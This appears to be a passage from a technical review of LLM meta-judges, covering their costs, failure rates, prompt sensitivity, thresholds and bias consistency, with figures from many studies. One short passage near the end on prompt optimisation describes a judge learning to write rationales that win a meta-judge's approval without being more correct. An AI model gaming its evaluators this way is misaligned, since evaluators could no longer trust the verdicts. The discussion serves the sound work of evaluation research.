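Many current models reason at length before they answer. Providers generally bill this reasoning as output even when the user can't see it, and it can make up most of the cost. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a test of judges on records of other models' reasoning, one pass by Claude Opus 4.6 over 200 records cost $79.13, of which $72.64 was for output. At the listed $25 per million tokens, that is about 14,500 output tokens per record. When output is this long, the extra text that a meta-judge reads hardly affects the price.

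More reasoning raises some models' costs more than others'. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected verdicts on 5,003 pairs of a text and a rubric criterion. Switching from default to high reasoning effort roughly doubled the cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash but raised the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna by only about a quarter. The switch didn't change their conclusions about accuracy.

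For AI agents, which work through many steps, input makes up the larger part of the judging cost. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports that judging one shopping task used an average of 79,000 input tokens and 11,200 output tokens across several rubrics. A meta-judge that reread all the input would cost $0.24 per task at Sonnet's input price, before counting its output.

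### Delays and failed outputs

A meta-judge can't start until the judge has finished. Independent meta-judges can run at the same time, but models in a discussion have to take turns. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a median response time of 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. At that speed, a judge followed by two parallel meta-judges would take about 4 seconds, and a judge followed by a discussion in which two models each speak twice would take more than 9.

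Each extra call also makes it more likely that an item will be delayed. One GPT-6 Astra call in 20 took longer than 3.86 seconds, so if delays are independent, 14 per cent of items that need three calls will include at least one call that slow. The delay hardly matters in an overnight evaluation, but it does matter when a system checks a chatbot's answers before users see them.

Each call can also fail to return a usable verdict. If 2 per cent of calls fail and nobody retries them, about 6 per cent of items that need three calls will be incomplete. Biskupski and Kleber saw several kinds of failure:

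- Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets, which broke the required format.
- Several models answered "somewhat_similar" when the only permitted labels were "similar" and "not_similar".
- Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful content, and content filters blocked so many inputs that Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.
- Qwen2.5 7B made many more formatting errors as a second-level judge than as a first judge, especially on items with long or complicated inputs.

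Retrying fixes random failures with a modest number of extra calls. If a share *f* of calls fail, each usable verdict takes 1/(1 − *f*) calls on average. Retrying doesn't fix refusals, which tend to recur on the same items. Because refusals occur mostly on harmful content, a safety evaluation with two layers may lose the items it was designed to test.

### Developing and validating the layer

The tokens for testing prompts cost little. Li and colleagues tested three rubrics with each of four models on 350 verdicts, and those 4,200 calls would cost about $71 at the example's prices. Biskupski and Kleber kept costs down by testing every combination of model and prompt on about 30 items per dataset, then running only the best on the full sets.

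Independent voting also takes fewer model calls to develop than discussion, because researchers can recombine stored verdicts. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, lists over 3,900 experimental configurations. Up to 2,400 of them are debates. The voting juries reused individual verdicts, so they needed no new model calls.

Labels are the larger expense. The catch rate *c* is a share of the wrong verdicts, so only labelled items that the judge got wrong help to measure it. Estimating a catch rate near 0.5 to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 96 wrong verdicts. To find that many, an evaluator would need to label about 240 random items if the judge is right 60 per cent of the time, 960 if it is right 90 per cent of the time, and 4,800 if it is right 98 per cent of the time. Measuring a single judge's accuracy to the same precision takes at most about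 96 labels.

Assuming a human label costs $1, validating the layer for a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time costs $960, nearly three times the $336 for the two meta-judges. The expense can be spread over many evaluations, but it recurs when the judge, the meta-judge or the task changes. Choosing a design takes more labels. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, divide their labelled data into three parts, for fitting the method, selecting judges and testing the result.

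### Cost per error removed

Let *C* be the cost of meta-judging one item. A filter discards (1 − *a*)*c* wrong verdicts per item, where *a* is the judge's base accuracy, so it costs

*C* / [(1 − *a*)*c*]

for each wrong verdict discarded. For correction of binary verdicts, with a false-alarm rate of *r*, the cost of each net error removed is

*C* / [(1 − *a*)*c* − *ar*].

If the denominator is negative, the evaluator is paying for a layer that adds errors. The table uses one meta-judge at $0.0168 per item, with *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1.

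| Base accuracy | Filtering: cost per wrong verdict discarded | Right verdicts discarded for each wrong one | Correction: cost per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.08 | 0.3 | $0.12 |
| 80% | $0.17 | 0.8 | $0.84 |
| 90% | $0.34 | 1.8 | adds errors |
| 98% | $1.68 | 9.8 | adds errors |

Li and colleagues' results vary just as widely. For each wrong verdict discarded, their weighted average would have cost $0.09 on reasoning questions and $0.94 on mathematics questions at the example's prices.

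### Other uses of the same money

Neither Li and colleagues nor Biskupski and Kleber compare a meta-judge with another use of the same budget. Li and colleagues' filter uses three calls per item, and their single-agent baseline uses two. They don't report how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger of their two meta-judges, would have done as the first judge on the same pairs. They also don't test running the original judge three times and keeping only unanimous verdicts, another way to filter that uses about the same number of calls.

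*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) comes closest to an equal-budget test, though it checks solutions rather than verdicts. It compares two methods. In the first, a model judges a solution up to 64 times and the judgments are put to a vote. In the second, layered method, a model breaks the solution into parts and proposes errors, and further calls confirm or reject each proposal, much like Shao and colleagues' meta-verification. With the false-negative rate held below a limit, the layered method had a true-negative rate at least as high as voting did at every token budget shown. This is encouraging, but the layered method had more settings to tune, and the budgets ran to 128,000 tokens per solution, over 40 times the size of the judge call in the example.

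#### A stronger judge

A more expensive judge isn't always more accurate. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra on 4,850 public test items and cost half as much. Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra but cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments. Moving from Jev to GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.71 for each error removed, and moving from Jev to GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $0.22. These costs are similar to the filtering costs in the table above for judges that are right 80 to 98 per cent of the time, but unlike filtering, a stronger judge gives a verdict on every item.

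#### Repeated runs and better prompts

Lail and Markham, of the evaluation company Composo AI, tested cheaper ways to improve a judge on 1,753 items from RewardBench 2. The judge scores four answers from 1 to 10, and the correct one must score highest. Some versions average eight scores for each answer, and some add a one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question. The table's cost unit is one pass over an item by GPT-5.4, and the last column is calculated from the rounded costs.

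| Judge | Accuracy | Cost | Extra cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one run | 71.7% | 1.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4, one run with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, eight runs | 81.5% | 5.0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4, eight runs with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs with criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight runs with criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 | 2 |

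Two meta-judges with the same per-token price as the judge add about 2.5 units of cost per item. The small models cost 2 units per corrected error, which the meta-judges couldn't match even if every verdict were wrong and they corrected them all. To match the cost per corrected error of eight GPT-5.4 runs, they would need to correct a net 6 errors per 100 items.

Other judges would probably gain less from repetition than these results suggest. Lail and Markham count every tie as an error. Averaging cut ties from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent of items, but the share of items on which GPT-5.4 clearly preferred a wrong answer rose from about 8 to 14 per cent. A judge that must choose one of two answers has no ties to break, so it would gain less. The cost figures assume that the provider charges for the input only once when it returns eight outputs, and all the models ran without reasoning.

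The first few repetitions bring most of the benefit. In Lail and Markham's tests, three runs captured about 70 per cent of the gain from eight, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) suggests that more than ten judge calls may be redundant. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) argues for giving more runs to items whose scores vary, since equal allocation wastes calls on items that need only one. Using a different model helps more than repetition when the judge makes the same error every time.

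#### Juries

The case for juries of small models goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Its panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, against $10 and $30. The panel also agreed better with human raters. On one set of factual questions, its Cohen's κ was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4. But Haiku alone reached 0.749 on that set and did slightly better than the panel on another, so most of the improvement in agreement came from replacing GPT-4, not from combining models.

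Newer tests show the savings more clearly than the gain in accuracy. In *Reasoning Jury*, three jurors based on the open model gpt-oss deliberated over the 200 records for $12.35, less than a sixth of the price of the single Opus 4.6 pass. They were also more accurate. They used 7.6 times as many tokens, so the saving depends entirely on the low price per token. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) found that juries of five small models cost 97 per cent less than juries of five frontier models but did not reach equivalent decisions. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), pooling judges of debate speeches gained about 5 points when the judges were weak and nothing when they were strong. Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury significantly more accurate than its best member.

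Zhu and colleagues show how much the value of another judge depends on the task. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, the best single judge was right 68.2 per cent of the time and a panel of all seven was right 66.9 per cent of the time. A selected subset, averaging 3.5 judges, was right 73.3 per cent of the time and used about 48 extra calls per error removed. On a set of hard mathematics problems, a full panel of five needed about 280 extra calls per error removed. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, their method stopped after one judge. These figures exclude the labels needed to select the judges.

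#### Checking only uncertain verdicts

If only a share *q* of items go to the meta-judges, the total cost per item is *C*_judge + *qC*. Sending a fifth of the 10,000 items to two meta-judges would cost $67 instead of $336.

There is good evidence for savings of this kind, but not for gains in accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev or a similar model judge every item, then sent the items with the least confident verdicts to an LLM judge. On most of their nine datasets, this matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. But when the second judge was a fast, low-priced model, the method beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The gain was limited because the first judge's confident errors never reached the second judge, which would rarely have caught them anyway. The LLM judges repeated 96 per cent of Jev's most confident errors,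 compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The second judge did not see the first verdict, so a meta-judge, which does, might do better or worse.

Some ways of reducing the first judge's computation also leave a meta-judge less to check. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) describes reading a judge's verdict from the first token it would produce and generating a full answer only when that token isn't a verdict. This avoided 85.5 per cent of the generations, and the shortcut gave a different verdict from the full answer on at most 5.5 per cent of the pairs where it applied. But those verdicts come without a rationale, as Jev's do, so a meta-judge could only judge the item again.

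Agreement among judges, like low confidence, can be a reason to check a decision. *JuryProbe* (2026), which deals with fact-checking panels, treats agreement as suspect when the judges are likely to miss the same false claims. It sends only high-risk decisions to accept a claim to a more expensive check against evidence, which can catch errors that every judge on the panel shares.

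## How much the result depends on the prompt

Two prompts can change the result of an evaluation with a meta-judge. The judge's prompt affects the verdict and rationale that the meta-judge reads, and the meta-judge's prompt affects which verdicts it accepts. Many experiments have reworded or reformatted judges' prompts, but the main direct evidence for meta-judges is Li and colleagues' comparison of four rubrics, which used models from 2024.

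### How the two prompts combine

A filter multiplies the judge's ratio of right to wrong verdicts by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *c*), where *r* is the false-alarm rate and *c* the catch rate. The judge's prompt determines the original ratio, and the meta-judge's prompt mostly determines the multiplier. Suppose that one judging prompt gives a base accuracy of 60 per cent and another 65 per cent, and that the multiplier is 1.5 with one meta-judging prompt and 2 with another. The precision of the accepted verdicts is then:

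| | Meta-judge prompt 1 | Meta-judge prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt 1 | 69% | 75% |
| Judge prompt 2 | 74% | 79% |

Changing the judge's prompt moves precision by about 4 points, and changing both the judge's and the meta-judge's prompts moves it by nearly 10. The effects could cancel out if the better judging prompt were paired with the worse meta-judging prompt. The two effects are also not fully separate. A judging prompt that asks for a one-line rationale gives the meta-judge less to check, so the catch rate may fall even if the meta-judge's prompt stays the same.

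Individual items are less stable than these averages. If rewording the first prompt changes 10 per cent of verdicts, and rewording the second independently changes 15 per cent of the meta-judge's decisions, 23.5 per cent of items will change in at least one layer. A meta-judge would make the evaluation more stable if it rejected mainly the verdicts that depend on wording, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

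### Four rubrics for one task

Li and colleagues gave their meta-judges the same 350 verdicts by GPT-4o-mini with different prompts:

- The one-sentence prompt, which is their baseline, asks for a single overall score from 1 to 5.
- The short rubric asks for a score from 1 to 5 on each of seven criteria, with a sentence describing each criterion and a phrase for each score.
- The long rubric has the same criteria, with three sentences on each and two on each score.
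- The binary rubric describes the criteria briefly and asks for one decision, "correct" or "wrong".

The table gives precision in per cent, with coverage in brackets where it is known. Coverage again has to be calculated from the published percentages. For 11 of the 12 combinations of model and seven-criterion rubric, only one set of whole numbers fits those percentages. The exception is Claude with the short rubric. Its published precision on coding, 70.50 per cent, must be a misprint, because no fraction of 42 or fewer verdicts rounds to that figure.

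| Meta-judge | One sentence | Short | Long | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 65.68 (67%) | 65.24 (47%) | 61.88 (91%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.89 | 68.65 (53%) | 67.84 (49%) | 63.38 (90%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 67.47 | 70.15 (57%) | 61.58 (97%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | – | 64.51 (84%) | 63.76 (85%) | 63.19 (93%) |

Claude's precision ranged from 61.58 per cent with the binary rubric to 70.15 per cent with the long one. This 8.57-point spread is slightly larger than the 8.37 points that Li and colleagues' best two-model combination gained over the baseline. The other three models did slightly better with the short rubric than with the long one, and GPT-4o-mini did best with a single sentence.

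The binary rubric did so badly because Claude accepted almost every verdict when using it. Claude rejected only 9 of the 350: 3 of the 134 wrong verdicts and 6 of the 216 right ones. With the long rubric, it rejected 74 of the wrong verdicts and 75 of the right ones.

The binary rubric differs from the others in several ways, but the one-sentence prompt helps narrow down the cause. Like the binary rubric, the one-sentence prompt asks for a single overall answer. It names only a few factors, such as accuracy and consistency, without describing them. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 5.5 points higher with it than with the binary rubric, probably because the standard for passing is stricter. Under the one-sentence prompt, a verdict passes only with a score above 4.5, so a whole-number score must be a 5, whereas under the binary rubric a meta-judge may call a verdict "correct" despite reservations.

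### How much could be chance

With 200 accepted verdicts, a precision near 70 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points. The difference between two such figures has a margin of about 9 points if the samples are independent. These samples overlap, which should narrow the margin, but we can't calculate by how much from the published percentages.

Claude's long rubric helped it distinguish wrong verdicts from right ones. Claude rejected 55 per cent of the wrong verdicts and 35 per cent of the right ones, and random rejection would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. The differences between short and long rubrics were at most 2.7 points and could easily be chance.

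The evidence on separate subjects is weaker still. Li and colleagues conclude that simpler rubrics suit coding, because criteria such as fairness and relevance to context apply less to programs and can mislead the meta-judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, repeats this as a general lesson. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The short and long rubrics have the same seven criteria, so comparing them can't show that irrelevant criteria hurt. The relevant comparison is between a one-sentence prompt, which gave GPT-4o-mini 66.67 per cent on coding, and the two scored rubrics, which each gave it 60.00 per cent. With the short rubric, 60 per cent was 15 right verdicts out of 25, so two more would have closed the gap.

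The slight losses from assigning roles or adding a third model to the panel discussion are weak evidence too. Li and colleagues suggest that the roles confused the models about their main task and that models in a larger panel amplified one another's errors. But they give no exact figures for either change, and chance alone could explain small differences on this sample.

Li and colleagues suggest that information overload caused the larger drop with a summariser, from 72.58 to 65.38 per cent. However, adding the summariser also changed the rule for accepting a verdict. Both models had to score a verdict above 4.5 without the summariser, but one summary score was enough with it. A looser rule would lower precision even if the summary were perfect. The 7.2-point drop is also within the 9-point margin for independent samples of 200, so chance may explain some or all of it.

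### The threshold

When a filter uses a threshold, small differences in scoring can change whether a verdict passes. On Li and colleagues' weighted scale, a verdict with 5 on every criterion would fail if its scores for accuracy, logical soundness and fairness dropped to 4. In the short rubric, a 5 for logical soundness means "highly logical" and a 4 means mostly logical with minor flaws, so whether a verdict passes depends heavily on how a model applies those two descriptions.

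Suppose a meta-judge scores 100 verdicts, 62 of them right. The invented figures below show what happens at different thresholds.

| Accept scores | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 4.5 | 30 | 8 | 79% | 38% |
| above 4.0 | 50 | 20 | 71% | 70% |
| above 3.5 | 58 | 30 | 66% | 88% |
| all | 62 | 38 | 62% | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 4.0 to 4.5 increases precision by 8 points but excludes 20 correct verdicts. If a new wording makes the meta-judge score every verdict half a point higher and the threshold stays at 4.5, precision falls from 79 to 71 per cent and coverage rises from 38 to 70 per cent, although the meta-judge ranks the verdicts as before. An evaluator who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that the new wording had made the meta-judge less able to assess quality.

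Comparing prompts at equal coverage avoids this mistake, for instance by accepting the top 40 per cent of verdicts under each prompt. Li and colleagues report results only at a fixed threshold of 4.5, so their table mixes differences in strictness with differences in ability. A binary rubric has no threshold to adjust, but an evaluator can rewrite the question to make it stricter.

### Rewording a judge's prompt

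Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure the effect of wording more precisely, but they test only judges, not meta-judges. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge answered the same item under two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Judges also answered repeats of an identical prompt, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The effect of rewording is the agreement between wordings minus the agreement between repeats.

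| Task | Average change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | −5.7 |
| Choosing the response people preferred | −4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | −3.4 |

The five-point scale accounts for much of the first result. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the loss shrank to 7.4 points. Most of the disagreements on the full scale were between neighbouring scores. When they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, their minimum for a meaningful effect.

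These results suggest that in a design like Li and colleagues', the meta-judges are more sensitive to prompt wording than the judge. The judge chooses between two answers, a task on which rewording has little effect, while the meta-judges give scores from 1 to 5. Averaging seven criteria should smooth out some of the variation, but one-point changes can still affect the result because of the threshold.

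Subasic, Levert and colleagues report much greater instability in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, with an original prompt and four paraphrases for each task. When the prompt was identical and the output had almost no randomness, repeated runs had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. When the wording varied, they report a kappa of 0.24, although their breakdown by model gives averages of 0.34 to 0.47. Ten people who rated 650 items under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so the models were far less stable than people by either calculation.

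Random variation between runs can lower agreement as much as rewording the prompt does. When Subasic and colleagues repeated an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that makes a model's output more varied, agreement dropped to 0.39. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of good answers. On average, 13.6 per cent of runs went against the majority verdict. A second, equivalent prompt, tried on 10 of the questions, changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so these figures probably overstate the instability of an ordinary evaluation.

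Rewording the prompt can change individual verdicts without changing how the models rank. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with each of the five wordings. The ranking stayed the same on one set of dialogues, but on a set of factual questions GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. Each ranking used only 100 samples per task, and models of similar quality change places easily. Individual scores on factual questions were among the most stable of any task, so stable scores don't guarantee a stable ranking.

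### Scales, labels and order

Coarse scores can also contradict a judge's own comparisons. In *TrustJudge* (2025), Wang, Song and colleagues had models score answers separately and then compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B, the two methods conflicted on 23.32 per cent of pairs. These conflicts included pairs in which the lower-scoring answer won and pairs in which answers with equal scores didn't tie. The comparisons also contradicted one another in 15.22 per cent of the sets they examined, for example when A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

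Wang and colleagues attribute much of the first problem to information lost in rounding. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60 per cent chance of scoring 4 and a 40 per cent chance of 5, and another a 60 per cent chance of 4 and a 40 per cent chance of 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected score, Σ *s* × P(*s*), is 4.4 for the first and 3.6 for the second. Wang and colleagues ask for scores on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, take the expected value and convert it back to the original range. To compare answers, one of their methods adds the probabilities from both orders. With Llama-3.1-70B, the two kinds of inconsistency fell to 14.89 and 4.40 per cent.

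Expected scores would also work for a meta-judge, if the provider discloses the probability of each score. If rewording the prompt raises the probability of a 5 from 49 to 51 per cent, with the rest on 4, the most likely score changes by a whole point but the expected score changes by only 0.02. Verdicts could still change when the expected score is close to the threshold.

The layout of the rubric also matters. Scoring from a rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour scores at particular places in the list. A few random reorderings of the scores were enough to reduce this error for most models. The order of the criteria also shifts scores when one prompt covers several of them, as Li and colleagues' rubrics do.

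*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing scores from highest to lowest, labelling them with letters or Roman numerals, and including an example answer that deserves full marks. This advice may not apply to every model. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a more general check: reversing the scale so that the lowest number is best, converting the scores back, and seeing whether they differ from the original scores by more than repeated runs of the original prompt differ from each other.

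The required output format can change both the verdict and the number of usable answers. Li and colleagues' binary prompt asks for the decision before the explanation. Biskupski and Kleber's judges mostly got worse with a reviewing prompt that used the same order. Neither study tested the opposite order, so the effect of deciding first is still unknown for meta-judges.

### A test protocol

An evaluator can measure prompt sensitivity with the following procedure:

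1. Write about five equivalent prompts for each layer and have people check that they ask for the same decision. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses six judging templates, each written by one author and checked by another on 50 samples. The check is important because Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark, in which one prompt reversed the meaning of the answers and so inflated disagreement for every judge.
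2. Run each prompt at least twice without changes, to measure ordinary randomness.
3. Divide the labelled items into a set for choosing prompts and thresholds and a held-out set for the final test. Keep items from the same source question together, since otherwise a prompt can do well on the test because of its fit to a question it has already met.
4. On the held-out set, report the mean and the range of precision and coverage across prompts, and the share of items whose outcome changed.
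5. Keep a fixed set of items and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

Testing every combination of five judge prompts and five meta-judge prompts takes 5 judge calls and 25 meta-judge calls per item. At the Sonnet 4.6 prices in the earlier cost example, that costs about $0.49 per item, or $146 for 300 items. Changing one prompt at a time takes 14 calls and costs about $0.22 per item, but it can miss prompts that work unusually well or badly together.

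If five prompts gave precisions of 69, 71, 74, 75 and 76 per cent, the evaluator would report a mean of 73 per cent and a range of 69 to 76. Reporting only the 76 would overstate the precision another evaluator should expect after a harmless rewording of the prompt.

Low agreement between repeats of the same prompt makes the results harder to interpret. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, software that lets a model work through tasks in steps. On coherence, agreement between identical prompts fell from 99.8 per cent when the model ran directly to 68.4 per cent in the harness. Agreement between different wordings fell less, from 79.2 to 56.0 per cent, so the gap attributed to rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the judgements had become less consistent. Evaluators should therefore report both agreement rates and test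 the models in the software they will use.

#### After a model update

Switching to a new model version can affect the result more than any of these prompt changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares versions of Claude Opus as reviewers of scientific papers. When told that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent. Three changes to the instructions or the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between old and new versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

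Newer model versions aren't reliably stricter or more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines five model updates in essay scoring, all of which changed how severely the model marked. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6.

The fixed items in step 5 show what kind of correction an update needs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores only if the new judge is uniformly harsher or more lenient. If the new judge ranks the items differently, the evaluator should use it to rescore the old outputs, and if it no longer distinguishes between the items, the evaluator should withhold its scores. With two layers, the evaluator has to recheck the meta-judge even when only the judge has changed, because the meta-judge is then reading new verdicts and rationales. Fixed items also help the evaluator tell a change in the judge from a change in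 the system under evaluation, which is the problem *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses.

### Choosing or combining prompts

Prompt optimisation means trying many prompts, often automatically, and keeping the one that scores best on labelled examples. Some of the apparent gain is luck. Suppose several prompts all have a true precision of 70 per cent and each accepts 200 verdicts. If their errors are independent, the best of five will score about 74 per cent on average, and the best of twelve about 75. Testing every prompt on the same items reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues compared rubrics, then used what they learned to design the rubric for a later test on the same questions, so that test was not fully independent.

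Optimising the prompt can still help when the candidate prompts differ in substance. Replacing the binary rubric, which made Claude accept nearly everything, was clearly worthwhile. Choosing between paraphrases is less useful. On the three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues found that the original prompt ranked third or fourth of five, but its correlation with the ratings was at most 0.02 below the best. The best paraphrase also varied between datasets, so picking the winner on one would mostly fit the prompt to that dataset. Individual verdicts would still change with the wording.

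Combining several wordings deals with the instability more directly. Subasic and colleagues accepted a score only if more than half of the five wordings produced it, which raised the correlation with human ratings above that of a simple average on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Average of five wordings | Majority score only | Majority score, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
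| Topical-Chat | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Much of the gain came from leaving out difficult items. On tasks with more than two possible scores, 41 per cent of items had no majority and so received no score. When Subasic and colleagues gave these items the average instead, the method beat simple averaging on only one of the three datasets. They also didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the benefit may come from repetition alone.

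Optimisation can also run in repeated rounds, as it does for judges' prompts in *PromptOps* (2026). Each round needs test labels that did not influence earlier choices, or the prompt will gradually fit the test set too.

What a prompt is optimised for matters as much as the data. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes optimising the prompts of models that answer legal questions so that a judge scores their answers highly. Prompts optimised for a lenient judge worked better with a strict judge than prompts optimised for a strict judge did with a lenient one, so the gains depended partly on how the judge tended to score. Tuning a judge's prompt to win a meta-judge's approval carries a similar risk, because the judge could start writing rationales that the meta-judge scores highly without reaching more correct verdicts. Reference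 labels are a safer target for both prompts.

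## Which biases a meta-judge resists, detects or shares

A meta-judge is stable if its final verdict stays the same when something irrelevant in the prompt changes, such as the order of the answers. It detects bias if it identifies that a judge's verdict came from such a feature, and it corrects bias if it replaces that verdict with the right one. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and most experiments measure only stability.

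### Four biases and their effect on consistency

The most detailed evidence on stability comes from Ma and colleagues. Their judges gave each of two answers a numerical score, and the answer with the higher score won. Equal scores counted as a tie. They then changed the prompt in one of four ways and recorded whether the verdict changed:

- **Position:** they swapped the order of the answers.
- **Verbosity:** they lengthened the second answer by a method that, according to earlier human checks, hardly improves its quality.
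- **Bandwagon:** they added a statement that most people prefer one of the answers.
- **Chain of thought:** they told the judge to reason through the task itself before assessing the answers.

The consistency rate, CR, is the share of pairs for which the verdict stayed the same.

The data were 480 answer pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions in eight categories, and 439 from CALM-Alignment, where human feedback marks one answer as better. In CALM-Alignment, the lengthened answer was always the worse one.

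GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 each served as the meta-judge. Each read a pool of two to four verdicts, then either selected the best one or reached its own verdict. Ma and colleagues shuffled the verdicts in the pool to keep the meta-judge's own position bias from distorting the results. The table gives consistency rates in per cent, calculated from the published figures by averaging over the three models and two datasets. The first row is for the same three models judging alone.

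| | Position | Verbosity | Bandwagon | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 80.9 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 85.3 |
| Pool of two, select | 79.7 | 72.8 | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| Pool of two, conclude | 79.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 82.9 |
| Pool of four, select | 82.5 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Pool of four, conclude | 83.5 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 84.0 |

Meta-judging clearly improved only position consistency, and only with larger pools. On the bandwagon test, the meta-judges did worse than a single judge in every comparison. Across all settings, meta-judging lowered consistency by an average of 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.8). It is more resistant to bias, as Ma and colleagues describe it, only in comparison with debate.

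They also write in their introduction that concluding reduces bias more than selecting does. Their test doesn't support this, because the average difference was 0.4 points and the confidence interval included zero. Individual results varied much more. When GPT-4o-mini concluded from a pool of four on CALM-Alignment, its position consistency rose from 79.3 to 85.4 per cent. When DeepSeek-V3 selected from a pool of four on the same data, its bandwagon consistency fell from 68.8 to 63.8 per cent.

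One possible reason for the difference between position and bandwagon bias is that judges may favour different places in the prompt, so their position biases partly cancel out when their verdicts are pooled. But a claim that most people prefer answer A pushes every judge towards A. The meta-judge then reads the same claim, along with a pool in which most verdicts may favour A.

The benefit of a larger pool is also hard to separate from the choice of judges. Every pool included R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B. On its own, this model had the lowest average consistency of the four on every test except verbosity, where DeepSeek-V3 was slightly lower. It supplied half the verdicts in a pool of two but a quarter in a pool of four, so some of the improvement may come from giving the least consistent judge a smaller share of the verdicts.

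Ma and colleagues changed the prompt for every model in the system, so the meta-judge saw the same swapped order or popularity claim as the judges. This is a sensible test of the whole system, but it doesn't show whether a meta-judge with an unchanged prompt would resist a judge's biased verdict.

### Consistency and accuracy

When only two verdicts are possible, a judge that is wrong on every item both before and after the change has a perfect consistency rate, because each item has only one wrong verdict and the judge gives it both times.

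The same reasoning sets limits on accuracy at any consistency rate. A verdict that changes is right in one version of the prompt and wrong in the other, so each changed item contributes exactly one right verdict out of two. The judge's average accuracy over both versions must therefore lie between

(1 − CR) / 2 and (1 + CR) / 2.

A judge with a consistency rate of 0.81, about the single judges' average for position bias, could have an accuracy anywhere from 9.5 to 90.5 per cent. A judge must be consistent to be highly accurate, but a consistent judge can still have almost any accuracy. Ties loosen these limits.

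A meta-judge can even raise consistency while lowering accuracy. The invented figures below are for 100 labelled pairs.

| | Right in both versions | Wrong in both versions | Verdict changed | Consistency | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 75 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 85% |
| With meta-judge | 75 | 15 | 10 | 90% | 80% |

The meta-judge made ten unstable verdicts stable, but all ten were wrong. An experimenter who measured only consistency would report a 10-point improvement.

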